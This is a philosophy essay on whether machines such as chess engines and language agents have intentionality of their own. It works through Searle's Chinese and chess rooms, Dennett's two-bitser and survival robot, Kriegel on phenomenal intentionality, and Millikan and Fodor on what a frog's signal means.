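Finding that a chess network encodes some information would still not prove that the network has a belief. Under Cummins's conditions, the information must also be available for reasoning and open to correction by evidence. It is available in a limited way, since the later layers use what the earlier ones compute. The network alone can't correct itself once it has proposed a move, but a complete engine can, because its search may reveal that the network's initial output was wrong. The engine is therefore a better candidate for having beliefs than the network that researchers usually probe.

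These findings narrow the dispute between Dennett and Fodor but don't settle it. Dennett allowed that a machine might contain states that correspond to the beliefs we ascribe to it, but denied that it had to. Fodor can welcome the evidence that activations carry information about the game and help to cause moves. But a pattern spread over many numbers isn't obviously a sentence in a code, and he needs more than a successful probe to show that it works like one. Both could accept the same account of how Leela chose a move and still disagree about a machine that played just as well but in which nobody could find anything that corresponded to a threat or a plan.

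The same disagreement arises over language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses agents in a simulated town, one of which had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents. Dispositionalists, who hold that having a belief consists in being disposed to act in certain ways, can point to the invitations. Representationalists such as Fodor can point to the files, which contain sentences that are true or false and that affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have beliefs and desires on either view, and remark that the agents' language of thought is English. The chess cases suggest testing whether the files have this effect by deleting the sentence about the party and seeing whether the invitations stop. An agent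 might also accept every invitation although nothing in its files records a liking for company, and that liking would then be much like the chess program's opinion about its queen.

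## Searle's case that only conscious minds have intentionality of their own

Searle thinks a state has meaning of its own only if it is conscious or could become conscious, and that running a program doesn't give a machine a way to get from its symbols to their meanings. Researchers can show that a number inside a chess engine carries information about the board and affects which move the engine plays. Searle could accept this and still say the number is about chess only for the people who study it.

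### The Chinese room and the chess room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and recognizes the characters only by their shapes. He uses a rule book in English to work out which characters to hand back in response to those that come in. Without his knowing it, the people outside call what they send him stories and questions, and what he returns answers. With a good enough rule book, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and as good as those he gives to questions about stories in English, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand the stories either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

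In 1999, two years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Searle adapted his Chinese room story to chess. His essay "I Married a Computer", in The New York Review of Books, reviews a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had suggested that Deep Blue was thinking. Searle imagines a man in a room who can't play chess. The man receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions, looks up what to do in a rulebook, and passes out more symbols. If the rules are good enough, he wins his games. People outside will say he is a good chess player, but he understands nothing about chess.

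According to Searle, Kasparov was literally playing chess because he was consciously studying the position and planning what to do, while nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. The computer searched and scored positions much as Shannon had proposed. It processed 200 million positions a second and, according to IBM, used about 8,000 factors to score them. Searle says Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

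The argument is a little harder to make about chess than about Chinese. Nobody could learn what a hamburger is from rules for rearranging characters, because hamburgers are outside the language, but a bishop is defined by how it moves. After a few years, the man might notice that certain symbols change only in certain ways and that play always stops when one of them has no escape. He would then know a good deal about chess without knowing what it was called. Searle could answer that the man would have discovered this by thinking about the symbols, which the book never told him to do, and that he could win just as often without noticing anything.

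### The premises and the systems reply

Searle also stated his argument in premises, which Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes in full. "Syntax" here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and "semantics" means their content. In slightly simpler words, the argument is:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Syntax is not the same as semantics and is not enough by itself to produce it.
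3. Minds have contents.
4. So having a program is not enough by itself for having a mind.

Hardly anyone denies that minds have contents, unless "contents" already means the intrinsic kind that Searle believes in. In a letter to The New York Review of Books after a 1995 review by Searle, Dennett claimed that all three premises of Searle's argument are false on the interpretation the argument needs. Searle reread Dennett's *Fast Thinking* and replied that Dennett hadn't seriously tried to attack any of the premises.

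The first premise is true of a program considered as a list of instructions. As Dennett points out, a program on a shelf can't even add two and two. A running program is a physical process, so the conclusion has to be that no machine has a mind solely because of the program it runs. This leaves open whether a machine could have a mind because of something else about it, and Searle agrees that it could. He thinks brains are machines, and he has no objection in principle to an artificial device that produces consciousness with a different chemistry.

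Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Searle reports that people at Berkeley gave him what he calls the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Kurzweil makes the same reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books, adding that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

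Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that the system doesn't understand it either, because it is only a part of him.

This inference is doubtful. One laptop can run a strong chess program and a weak one, and what is true of one program need not be true of the other or of the laptop as a whole. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but says that the process the man carries out does, provided it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

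The intentional stance supports separating the man from the process he carries out. Suppose he has memorized a chess program and receives the symbols for the position with the undefended knight on d2. An observer who ascribes a desire to win and knowledge of the checkmate will correctly predict that he won't return the symbol for taking the knight. But if she asks him in English why he left the knight alone, he won't know what she is talking about. If she offers him lunch to stop, he may stop, and the chess position would not have helped her predict that. She therefore needs to ascribe one set of beliefs and desires to the man and another to the process.

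Searle would say that both sets of ascriptions describe the process only as if it had intentionality. He objects that the systems reply begs the question, because its only reason for saying that the system understands is that the system gives the right answers, and his example was supposed to show that right answers aren't enough. He adds that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which.

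Searle's Chinese room is a fair objection to anyone who treats the room's answers as proof of understanding. But it doesn't prove that there is no understanding. Everyone agrees that the man in the room would notice no understanding of Chinese in himself, and Searle needs a further reason to think that there is none in the process.

### Adding a camera and an arm

Searle also says that nothing in Deep Blue itself prevents its symbols from standing for baseball plays or dance steps. A camera and a mechanical arm would rule out most such readings. This is the idea behind the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale. According to this reply, if a computer controls a robot that sees and acts, its symbols have the right connections with the world and it can understand what they mean.

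Searle answers the robot reply in two ways. First, its proponents concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since they add causal connections with things outside the computer. Second, the man could still be inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he returns would move the arm, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before.

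The first answer is correct, but it also limits the argument. If the second premise is only that syntax by itself is not enough, it leaves open whether syntax together with a camera and an arm would be. Searle needs the second answer to rule this out, and that answer has the same weakness as his reply about memorizing the rules. Searle is right that the man doesn't know where the symbols come from, but a defender of the robot doesn't claim that he does.

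Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses Searle's argument to deny that language models could be morally responsible for what they write. Keshet contrasts someone who judges that there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, but a thermometer with the wrong reading is only malfunctioning. Keshet argues that responsibility requires commitments, and that commitments require intentionality that is meaningful to the agent itself. On this view, language models have only derived intentionality because they learn to predict the next piece of text. Keshet extends this to models that also process images or sound, arguing that their outputs still depend mostly on patterns in text.

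One of Keshet's reasons is that the training objective encodes regularities in how people use language, not meaning or truth. This doesn't settle what a trained network represents. AlphaZero's training contained no explicit reference to threats of checkmate, yet researchers could recover information about such threats from its activations. Keshet could reply that this information means something only to the researchers, but that is the claim at issue.

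### Whether the machine computes at all

Searle came to think that he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument, where he accepted that computers really manipulate symbols and denied only that running a program could give the symbols meaning. In his reply to Dennett's letter, he appeals to his claim that being a computer, like being a chair, depends on an observer. If so, even the syntax isn't intrinsic to the machine's physics.

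*Searle's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents Searle's reasoning as starting from the premise that if many kinds of thing can run a program, then everything can. That doesn't follow if running a program requires the right causal connections between states. Searle concedes that this definition would rule out the wall he described as running Wordstar.

Even if Searle is right that a circuit runs a program only because we interpret it that way, this claim fits awkwardly with his room argument, where he argues that a program leaves out meaning. If the program is only our description of the circuit, the circuit could have features that the description leaves out, just as a description of a brain's weight leaves out its thoughts. Searle can reply that we have no reason to think the circuit has any such features, since its designers weren't trying to reproduce the brain's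 power to cause consciousness. He admits that he can't prove a computer isn't conscious, any more than he can prove that his chair isn't.

People, by contrast, sometimes compute in a sense that doesn't depend on an observer, as when they consciously add two and two. Searle points out that "computer" once meant a person who computes. So the man in the chess room is literally a computer, and on Searle's view Deep Blue is one only relative to us. Searle could say this helps his case, because if a man who really follows the rules doesn't learn chess by doing so, it is hard to see why a machine that doesn't really follow them would.

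### Why Searle thinks content requires consciousness

Searle complains that Dennett misread the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness. He says the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. Searle ties intentionality to consciousness with a separate claim, the Connection Principle, which states that any unconscious state that is really about something must in principle be able to become conscious.

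In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) illustrates the principle with his memory of his boyhood home. He rarely thinks about the house, but Searle accepts that the brain state preserving the memory is about the house, because Dennett can bring the memory to mind. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that something in the brain is about possible grammars, and the vision scientist David Marr held that the brain constructs a kind of sketch of what we see. Nobody can bring these states to mind, so on Searle's principle they have only as-if intentionality. By the same principle, a chess computer's states could have intentionality of their own only if the machine were capable of consciousness.

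Searle's reason for the principle is what he calls aspectual shape. We always think of a thing in some way or other, as Philip can think of Cicero without thinking of him as Tully. We can put the argument in steps:

1. A state with intentionality of its own represents its object under some aspect.
2. Only conscious states, or states that could become conscious, have an aspect of their own.
3. So a state that could never become conscious has no intentionality of its own.

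Dennett doubts the second step. An aspect seems to him to be just the description under which someone is aware of a thing, and Searle hasn't given a good reason why there couldn't be unconscious descriptions. Chess programs seem to provide some. A program that looks only one move ahead registers the knight on d2 as a piece it can win, while a program that looks further registers the same knight as one it can't safely take, and this difference affects what they do. Searle would say that these descriptions are ours and that the machines contain only different patterns of voltage. But a memory that nobody is recalling is also just a physical state of the brain, so he needs to explain why the same isn't true of it. He answers that the memory could become conscious, which assumes the principle he is defending.

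Dennett also imagines scientists studying a spider. They find one state of its nervous system that varies with the position of a fly in the web, another that varies with the best route to the fly, and a third that varies with the second-best route. Searle holds that a creature is either conscious or not, and he says he has no idea whether grasshoppers or snails are. On his view, these states may really be about the fly and the routes if spiders are conscious, but otherwise the scientists are only speaking metaphorically when they describe them that way. Dennett asks how the scientists are supposed to know whether they are speaking literally or metaphorically, since it would make no difference to their account of how the spider catches the fly.

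Searle says that scientists can describe how unconscious processes work without ascribing any mental content to them. But he denies that organs have functions apart from those we assign to them. On his view, an aeroplane's wings are for flying because conscious engineers designed them for that, whereas an eagle's wings aren't really for anything. By the same reasoning, it is more accurate to say that a chess program's move generator has a function than to say that its human opponent's eye does, although the move generator's function also comes from people.

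### What intrinsic intentionality would do

Searle says a machine would need the brain's causal powers to have a mind. Dennett agrees that the brain has remarkable causal powers, but thinks the one that matters is its power to control quick, intelligent behaviour. Two machines could run the same program, one of them a million times more slowly because it is made of beer cans and string. Dennett says we might call the fast one a mind, but not the slow one, because only the fast one could guide a body through the world.

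The man in the chess room would be very slow. In three minutes, Deep Blue would examine 36 billion positions. A man who worked through one position a minute, without sleeping, would need more than 68,000 years to examine as many. Dennett thinks it possible that only living tissue could run the right program fast enough to match a human being. Biology would then matter because of its speed, as fast chips do, and he sees no conflict between this and the view that the right program, running at the right speed, is a mind.

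When Kurzweil made a similar point, Searle replied that the man was meant only to illustrate that symbol manipulation doesn't amount to meaning, not to carry out all the steps. He seems right that speed and meaning are different, since someone who plays chess by post and takes a month over each move is still thinking about her bishop. The room's slowness makes our intuitions about it unreliable but doesn't explain where meaning comes from.

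For Searle, the important causal power is the power to produce conscious mental states, and he allows that something could control behaviour perfectly well without it. He imagines doctors replacing your failing brain, bit by bit, with silicon chips. In one version, you go blind but hear your own voice say that it sees a red object, and your awareness shrinks to nothing while your body goes on behaving normally. Dennett objects that Searle has overlooked the possibility that, as you fade away, a new consciousness is taking over your body and speaking for itself. Neither you nor the doctors could find out whether this had happened.

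Dennett objects more broadly that intrinsic intentionality, as Searle describes it, makes no difference to what a brain does. If chips without it could produce the same behaviour, it seems to contribute nothing. This goes too far, because an electric car can go as fast as a petrol car, but petrol still makes a difference to the car that runs on it. Kasparov's conscious thoughts could have led him to his moves even if Deep Blue found equally good moves without any. Searle does think consciousness is useful, and suggests that it evolved partly because it makes animals more flexible and creative.

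Dennett thinks this suggestion is inconsistent with the story about the chips. The car shows how Searle could hold both views, since one kind of system may need consciousness for something that another does without it. But if consciousness usually makes creatures more flexible, then flexible behaviour is some evidence of consciousness, and your body's behaviour after the operation would be some evidence that someone was still conscious. Searle says that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence that it is conscious. So he has no way to tell whether the chips are conscious until neuroscientists discover how brains cause consciousness, which he says they have hardly begun to do.

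### Whether Deep Blue really played chess

In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), published ten years after the match, Dennett answers the complaint that machines don't really play chess by asking what really playing it would be. He says that Kasparov's brain is, so far as we know, also a search engine, with many parts working at once and excellent methods for ignoring unpromising moves. He argues that crediting Kasparov with insight doesn't help, because it only means Kasparov didn't know how the moves came to him. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but Kasparov had also learned from players, coaches and books that passed on hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. Dennett adds that neurons don't know anything about chess, just as a computer's parts don't.

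The point about neurons answers one part of Searle's case well. If Deep Blue couldn't be thinking about chess because each step inside it is mechanical, then Kasparov couldn't be either, since his neurons work mechanically too. The engineers' work also doesn't show that Deep Blue's play was really theirs, because by the same reasoning Kasparov's play would belong to his coaches.

Dennett is less convincing about how similar Kasparov and Deep Blue were. He says that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chose its moves, so we have no evidence that it worked very differently from Deep Blue. But the same ignorance leaves us little evidence that they worked in much the same way. Dennett expects to be accused of begging the question, and replies that no one has described any way for a brain to do the work except by computing.

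Searle could accept that Kasparov's brain searched through moves, because he never said that intelligent behaviour needs a special method. He says that Kasparov's neurons caused him to be conscious of the game and that Deep Blue's circuits caused no such consciousness. Dennett has shown that we can't call competence fake just because simple parts produce it. To answer Searle completely, Dennett would also have to show that playing chess, or thinking about it, doesn't require consciousness.

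One difference in play that Dennett mentions is that computers didn't know when to accept a draw, because they couldn't get bored or worry about losing the other players' respect. He describes draw offers as the point where the closed world of chess meets a world in which life is short and other things matter more.

### Experience as a source of content

Searle ties content to consciousness, but his principle allows an unconscious state to be really about something. Other philosophers tie the two more closely with the idea of "phenomenal intentionality", the content that an experience has purely because of what it is like to have it. Byrne, in *Phenomenal Intentionality*, reports that Uriah Kriegel traces the term to papers by Brian Loar and by Terry Horgan and John Tienson, and tentatively credits the idea to Brentano. When a chess player sees a rook at the far end of an open file, her experience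 doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it. It already presents something as over there and as having a certain shape.

Metapsychology's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes how supporters of phenomenal intentionality disagree about the source of other intentionality. Kriegel and Colin McGinn say that it all derives from the phenomenal kind. Searle says it may also derive from states that could be phenomenal but currently aren't. Horgan and others require only that it derive from intentionality suitably related to the phenomenal kind.

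Kriegel's book *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) is especially relevant to the chess computer because it traces intentionality to consciousness, as Searle does, but also relies on interpretation, as Dennett does. According to Orlando's (2012) review of the same title, Kriegel divides intentional states into two groups. Experiential states, which include perceptions, emotions and conscious thoughts, get their content from their experiential character. All other states get theirs from an ideal interpreter. An unconscious belief has the content that such an interpreter, following a principle of charity, would consciously ascribe to it under ideal conditions. Kriegel suggests treating the meanings of words in the same way.

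He also needs to explain how experiences get their content, and he offers two theories. According to the first, an experience is about whatever it tracks, roughly as a fuel gauge tracks the level of petrol. Unlike with the gauge, another mental state must also track the experience as tracking that thing. The main difficulty is that people can have experiences of things that couldn't exist, such as an impossible triangle in an Escher drawing, and there seems to be nothing for these experiences to track.

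The second theory, adverbialism, avoids this by denying that such an experience is a relation to anything. Someone dancing a waltz is dancing in a certain way, not related to an object called a waltz. Similarly, a player who seems to see a threat that isn't on the board would be experiencing "threat-wise", with no threat for her to be related to. Kriegel thinks this theory can't be reconciled with treating intentionality as a natural phenomenon, so he mildly prefers the tracking theory.

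If we apply his account of unconscious states to machines, a chess computer without experiences could still have beliefs. An ideal interpreter would presumably say that the program that took the knight falsely believed h7 was empty. That ascription would be literally true, whereas Searle would call it a figure of speech. But the belief's content would consist in what a conscious interpreter would ascribe, so the machine would have no content of its own.

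On Kriegel's view, many human states would also have content only through interpretation. These include Dennett's memory of his boyhood home when he isn't thinking about it, and the unconscious habits that guide where a grandmaster looks. Searle draws the line between people and chess computers, whereas Kriegel draws it between the grandmaster's conscious and unconscious states.

Kriegel's combination also avoids a difficulty in Dennett's theory. Byrne objected that a theory can't fully explain belief by saying what an interpreter would believe. Kriegel's account isn't circular, because his interpreter's ascription is conscious and gets its content from experience. The chess program can also have content without anybody actually interpreting it. Its content is therefore derived in a weaker sense than that of a shopping list, which gets its meaning from a real person. The program's content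 depends on consciousness only in that we have to mention a conscious interpreter to explain what it is for the program to have that content.

Kriegel suggests that the ideal interpreter may decide what a state is about by detecting what it tracks. If a number in a program changes whenever somebody moves a certain wooden rook, the interpreter will notice this and say that the number is about the rook. Orlando asks why we then need the interpreter. She argues that either the causal connection or the interpretation gives the number its content, but not both. If the connection does, the content no longer depends on consciousness, and Kriegel has lost his reason for calling it derived.

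Kriegel could answer that a joke is funny because of its wording and timing, although being funny still consists in being likely to amuse people. Likewise, the camera could explain why the interpreter gives a certain answer, while having that content still consisted in getting that answer from the interpreter. The comparison works for jokes because we can't say what being funny is without mentioning amusement. Kriegel would have to show that we can't say what it is for a number to be about a rook without mentioning a conscious interpreter, and people who explain content by tracking think they can say what it is without mentioning one.

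Kriegel's preferred theory of experience also makes it harder to distinguish people from machines. If an experience is a tracking state that a further state tracks, then a chess engine might have experiences. It could have one state that varied with the position on the board and another that monitored whether the first was working properly. Kriegel would have to accept that the engine had experiences or say what else it lacked. Adverbialism doesn't have this consequence, but Orlando thinks it leaves the basic notion obscure. Kriegel's clearest statement about an experience directed "threat-wise" is that, if it were accurate, it would be suitably related to a threat. This explains a supposedly non-relational property by means of a relation.

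Dennett rejects Searle and Kriegel's shared starting point, that consciousness is the foundation of all intentionality. He considers consciousness an advanced achievement that other mental processes make possible. If he is right, the content of a conscious experience needs explaining as much as the content of a memory or a number in a chess program.

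## Dennett's argument that human intentionality is derived too

In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", Dennett argued that natural selection gave human thoughts their meaning in much the same way that programmers give a chess computer's states theirs. According to Allen's *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (1995), Dennett had already argued in 1969 that computers have only derived intentionality. The 1987 essay extended that claim to people. Roughly, Allen explains, we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they are for in evolutionary terms.

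The essay grew out of a conversation with Fodor about misrepresentation. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disc) as a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett hadn't expected Fodor to agree with Searle, and he came to see the issue as a basic division in the field. Fodor, Searle and many others thought that people mean things without getting their meaning from anything else. Dennett denied that we are such beings, which he called "Unmeant Meaners" after Aristotle's description of God as the Unmoved Mover.

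### The machine that moved to Panama

Dennett and Haugeland call the vending machine a two-bitser, after "two bits", American slang for a quarter. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine enters a state, Q, which we might take to mean "a genuine US quarter is here". Certain slugs also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects good quarters. These are mistakes only because the people who make, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Physical laws alone don't make them mistakes, since a slug produces Q by the same laws as a quarter does.

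Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama's quarter-balboas were made from the same metal stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't distinguish the two. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same physical state that a US quarter did, but in Panama the machine's job is to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The state now means something else, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

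Dennett thinks that what the state means when the first balboa drops in depends on how the machine got there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect balboas, the state means "balboa" from the first coin. If the machine arrived by mistake, the state means nothing when the first coin drops in, but it will come to mean "balboa" as soon as somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

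In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), a reply to critics, Dennett explains that he chose a very simple machine because he wanted a case where nobody would suspect a hidden fact about which coins the machine had got wrong. He could then challenge his opponents to say what makes people different.

Dennett's human example is a man, Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Twin Earth has no horses, only schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to another species. If we take Jones there without his knowledge and show him a schmorse, does he falsely believe it is a horse or correctly believe it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents say he really believes one or the other (or perhaps neither), whether or not anyone can find out which. Dennett thinks Jones is a more sophisticated two-bitser and that the same rules of interpretation apply to both.

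### Asleep until 2401

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone may put a road through it. A safer plan is to place the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move out of danger. Dennett points out that plants follow roughly the first strategy and animals the second.

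Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, their robots will compete with yours for fuel and fresh water, and yours will have to work out when to cooperate with them. It will need to keep track of its own states, and it will be able to tell others what it takes those states to mean. It may spend a century on a project you would never have chosen. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

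Dennett's opponents have to say that the robot would still have no original intentionality, because you built it for your own purposes. He replies that in that case we have none either. He takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins the idea that living things are survival machines for their genes. Genes can't respond quickly to danger, any more than you could in your capsule, but they have survived because they help to build bodies that can. Our interests and theirs can also diverge, as the robot's plans can diverge from yours. We can set out the argument like this:

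1. Anything that people build has only derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is.
2. So the survival robot has only derived intentionality.
3. Natural selection made people to preserve their genes, much as you made the robot to preserve you.
4. Nothing else about people makes their intentionality different in kind from the robot's.
5. So people have only derived intentionality.

The first premise comes from Dennett's opponents. They can escape the conclusion by rejecting that premise, but they would then have to admit that a robot built by people could have thoughts of its own, which most of them wanted to deny.

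Dennett regards the third premise as ordinary biology. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed it as too radical, since no one disputes that human bodies come from a process that favours the "interests" of genes. He is probably right about the biology, but his opponents can accept it and still doubt that the process gives our thoughts their meaning.

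The fourth premise is harder to defend. Searle would reject it because people are conscious. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thinks learning can make intentionality original, although he allows that a robot could learn too. The robot story therefore works mainly against someone who thinks a thing's intentionality is derived simply because somebody built it for a purpose.

### Whether thinkers know what their thoughts mean

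Dennett concludes that thinkers have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, and that when it is unclear what a state is for, there may be no deeper fact about what it means. He expects people to dislike both conclusions.

The argument against special authority starts from the two-bitser, whose state changed its meaning when the machine's job changed. Nobody could have discovered this by looking inside the machine. If our thoughts also get their meaning from what they are for, we can't be sure of discovering it by looking inward. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, gives an example from his brief career as a baseball umpire. On a close call at first base, he jerked his thumb to signal that the runner was out while shouting "Safe!" The players demanded to know which he meant, and he couldn't tell them. He settled on "safe" because he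 had more practice with words than with hand signals, an inference anyone else could have made.

This shows that people sometimes have to interpret themselves, but not that they always do. Dennett quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke asking whether he doesn't know directly that he means plus by "plus", and most people would answer yes, as Kripke expects.

Suppose a chess player says, "I think my bishop is trapped." She may have no idea what makes her thoughts be about bishops, and if someone secretly moved her to a planet with a slightly different game, she might not notice. But she uses the same concept in reporting her belief as in having it, so "bishop" means the same in her report as in her thought. Her report can therefore be correct even if her surroundings or ancestry determine its meaning. Dennett is right that she can't tell by introspection how her meaning differs from that of a double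 on the other planet, but she may still be better placed than an onlooker to say what she believes.

### What the frog's eye detects

Dennett's more radical claim is that there may be no deeper fact about what the umpire meant, not even one hidden from him in his own brain. If scientists found a sentence there, Dennett argues, they would only have another text to interpret. He accepts that this sometimes helps. In one of his stories, a man named Paul scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before falling into a coma. Scientists discover from his brain that he was writing in French, in which the words mean "Large legacy—sixteen bears!" But if they found both "out" and "safe" in the umpire's brain, that wouldn't settle what he meant.

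A frog provides a simpler test. It snaps at small dark things that move, which in the wild are often flies, but it will also swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses it one. Whether the signal from its eye is then false depends on what the signal means:

| If the signal means | When someone tosses a pellet, it is |
|---|---|
| "There is a fly" | false |
| "There is food" | false |
| "Something small and dark is moving" | true |
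| "There is a fly or a pellet" | true |

We can get rid of any error by adding another "or" to the meaning. The frog then never misrepresents anything, but we can no longer explain what its eyes do for it.

Dennett thinks we have to ask what such a signal is for, and that the answer will often be rough. Many animals, from fish to human beings, are very good at detecting patterns symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built symmetrical things like churches and suspension bridges, such a pattern nearly always came from another animal facing the viewer. The signal would then mean something like "someone is looking at you". It could also mean "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett doesn't think there is any principled way to choose between these, beyond asking how the detector normally helps the animal.

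Fodor objects that natural selection can't determine meaning precisely enough. If all the small dark moving things around a pond are flies, a frog that catches small dark moving things eats as well as one that catches flies, so selection can't favour either. Yet people can think about flies without thinking about small dark things. Fodor concludes that human thoughts must get their meaning some other way. Dennett accepts that selection leaves meaning inexact in places, and concludes that our thoughts are inexact there too.

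Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who also explains meaning by natural selection, thinks selection leaves much less open. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she points out that a successful snap of the tongue leads to another generation of frogs because the frog gets something nourishing, not because what it catches is small and dark. This rules out "something small and dark is moving" as the signal's meaning, even if everything of that kind is a fly. It doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "food" or some particular protein, and Millikan accepts that this is vague. But she thinks uncertainty about a frog's signal, or about one human concept, needn't spread to everything else the creature represents. Dennett, by contrast, often relies on Quine and Davidson, whose arguments suggest that we could reinterpret a large part of someone's beliefs at once.

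Millikan also warns against confusing a lack of evidence with a lack of facts. We may never know what pressures shaped the plates on a stegosaurus's back, but this doesn't mean there weren't any. Selection leaves a function indeterminate only in special cases, such as when two selection pressures conflict. The peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A sense organ could similarly be a compromise between detecting two slightly different things, and its signals would then be ambiguous.

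This helps with Jones, who learned about horses from horses. Schmorses played no part in his education or ancestry, so when he meets his first one, it seems natural to say that he mistakes it for a horse. Dennett's rule for the vending machine that arrives in Panama by mistake also suggests that Jones has no belief about schmorses yet, since nobody chose him for his ability to detect them. If he lived among schmorses for twenty years, it would be harder to say what he believes.

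Dennett has a better example of missing facts about meaning. In it, people who live near marshes use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas, and the only such gas they have come across is methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, are they wrong? "Glug" might mean methane or any gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and they have never had a reason to distinguish these. Once they learn some chemistry they will have to choose, but there seems to be no fact about which one they meant before.

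A trained chess engine could be in the same position. Suppose its developers adjust the network until its scores correlate reliably with winning. A high score might mean that White can force a win, or that White usually wins from positions of that general sort. In training, these two claims are nearly always both true or both false. But in a fortress, White has far more material and can't make progress, so a high score is false if it has the first meaning and possibly true if it has the second. If nothing in the training or in how people use the engine favours either meaning, there may be no fact about whether the engine has made a mistake.

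Even if Dennett is right that our thoughts are sometimes indeterminate, their intentionality need not be derived. The marsh dwellers' thoughts about glug could be unclear in meaning and still be entirely their own. Conversely, a sign that says "Keep off the grass" has a perfectly clear meaning, but gets it from whoever put it up and the people who read it.

### Reasons that nobody has thought of

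Dennett raises a difficulty for his own argument. A shopping list gets its meaning from someone who has thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts, so it is unclear how anything could get its meaning from selection. Genes look like a perfect case of as-if intentionality, and it would be odd if real thoughts depended on a figure of speech. He adds that genes don't do the designing, but only benefit from it.

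Dennett answers that reasons existed long before anyone could think of them. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It doesn't know the reason, which is that it will no longer have to compete for its foster parents' attention. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It can explain what cuckoos do without any creature representing it, because chicks that behaved this way in the past were more likely to survive and reproduce. In the same way, we have hearts because they pump blood, and the sound they make is only a side effect.

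Dennett even argues that selection passes a version of Quine's substitution test. Cells contain enzymes that correct mistakes in the making of proteins, so that only about one in every 3,000 of a protein's building blocks is wrong. The enzymes have no notion of a mistake, but selection favoured them because the things they remove are mistakes. If we replace "mistakes" with a chemical description of the same things, we lose that explanation. This is a weak result, because a compass and a sieve pass the test too, and a sieve isn't about anything. If all the small marbles in a box are green, a sieve will separate them because they are small and not because they are green.

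In his 1993 reply, Dennett says that natural selection and human engineers differ only in degree. Some engineers adopt whatever design occurs to them, others have brilliant insights, and none is sure to find the best solution. That is true, but even a dull engineer who sets out to build a coin detector thinks about coins before the detector exists. Dennett agrees that nothing like this happens in natural selection.

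Derived intentionality, as we have defined it, has to come from something that already has intentionality. If natural selection has none, ours isn't derived from it, however much selection explains about us. If selection does have some, ours may be derived, but selection's own is original. Dennett leans towards the second answer, since he says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. He likes ending the regress this way because selection represents nothing and so leaves nothing further to interpret. But it is hard to see how a process that represents nothing could be about anything, and if selection isn't about anything, our intentionality isn't derived from it.

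Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa criticize "The Myth of Original Intentionality", another paper in which Dennett defends this view. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), they find four claims that he appears to want:

1. People have no original intentionality.
2. All the intentionality that people have is derived.
3. Original and derived intentionality don't really differ.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

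Adams and Aizawa argue that Dennett doesn't establish any of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are worth separating because some of them conflict. Humans can't have only derived intentionality unless it differs from original intentionality, and natural selection can't have original intentionality if nothing does.

They also consider the view that language came first and thoughts got their content from it, perhaps because the alarm calls of vervet monkeys already meant something before the monkeys had any intention to communicate. The calls' content would then not be derived, so the fourth claim would still be false. Finally, they say that if people are born with some mental representations, these aren't representations for the genes, because the genes don't use them. This is an important difference from the shopping list, which somebody reads. The sleeper doesn't read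 the robot's states either, but she did have a purpose when she built it.

Dennett could reply that he uses "original intentionality" in his opponents' sense, to mean meaning that is always exact and doesn't depend on what a state is for. If so, he needs only the first and fourth claims, and the second is a provocative way of putting them. His argument is more convincing on this reading, but it no longer shows that human intentionality is derived in the way a shopping list's is.

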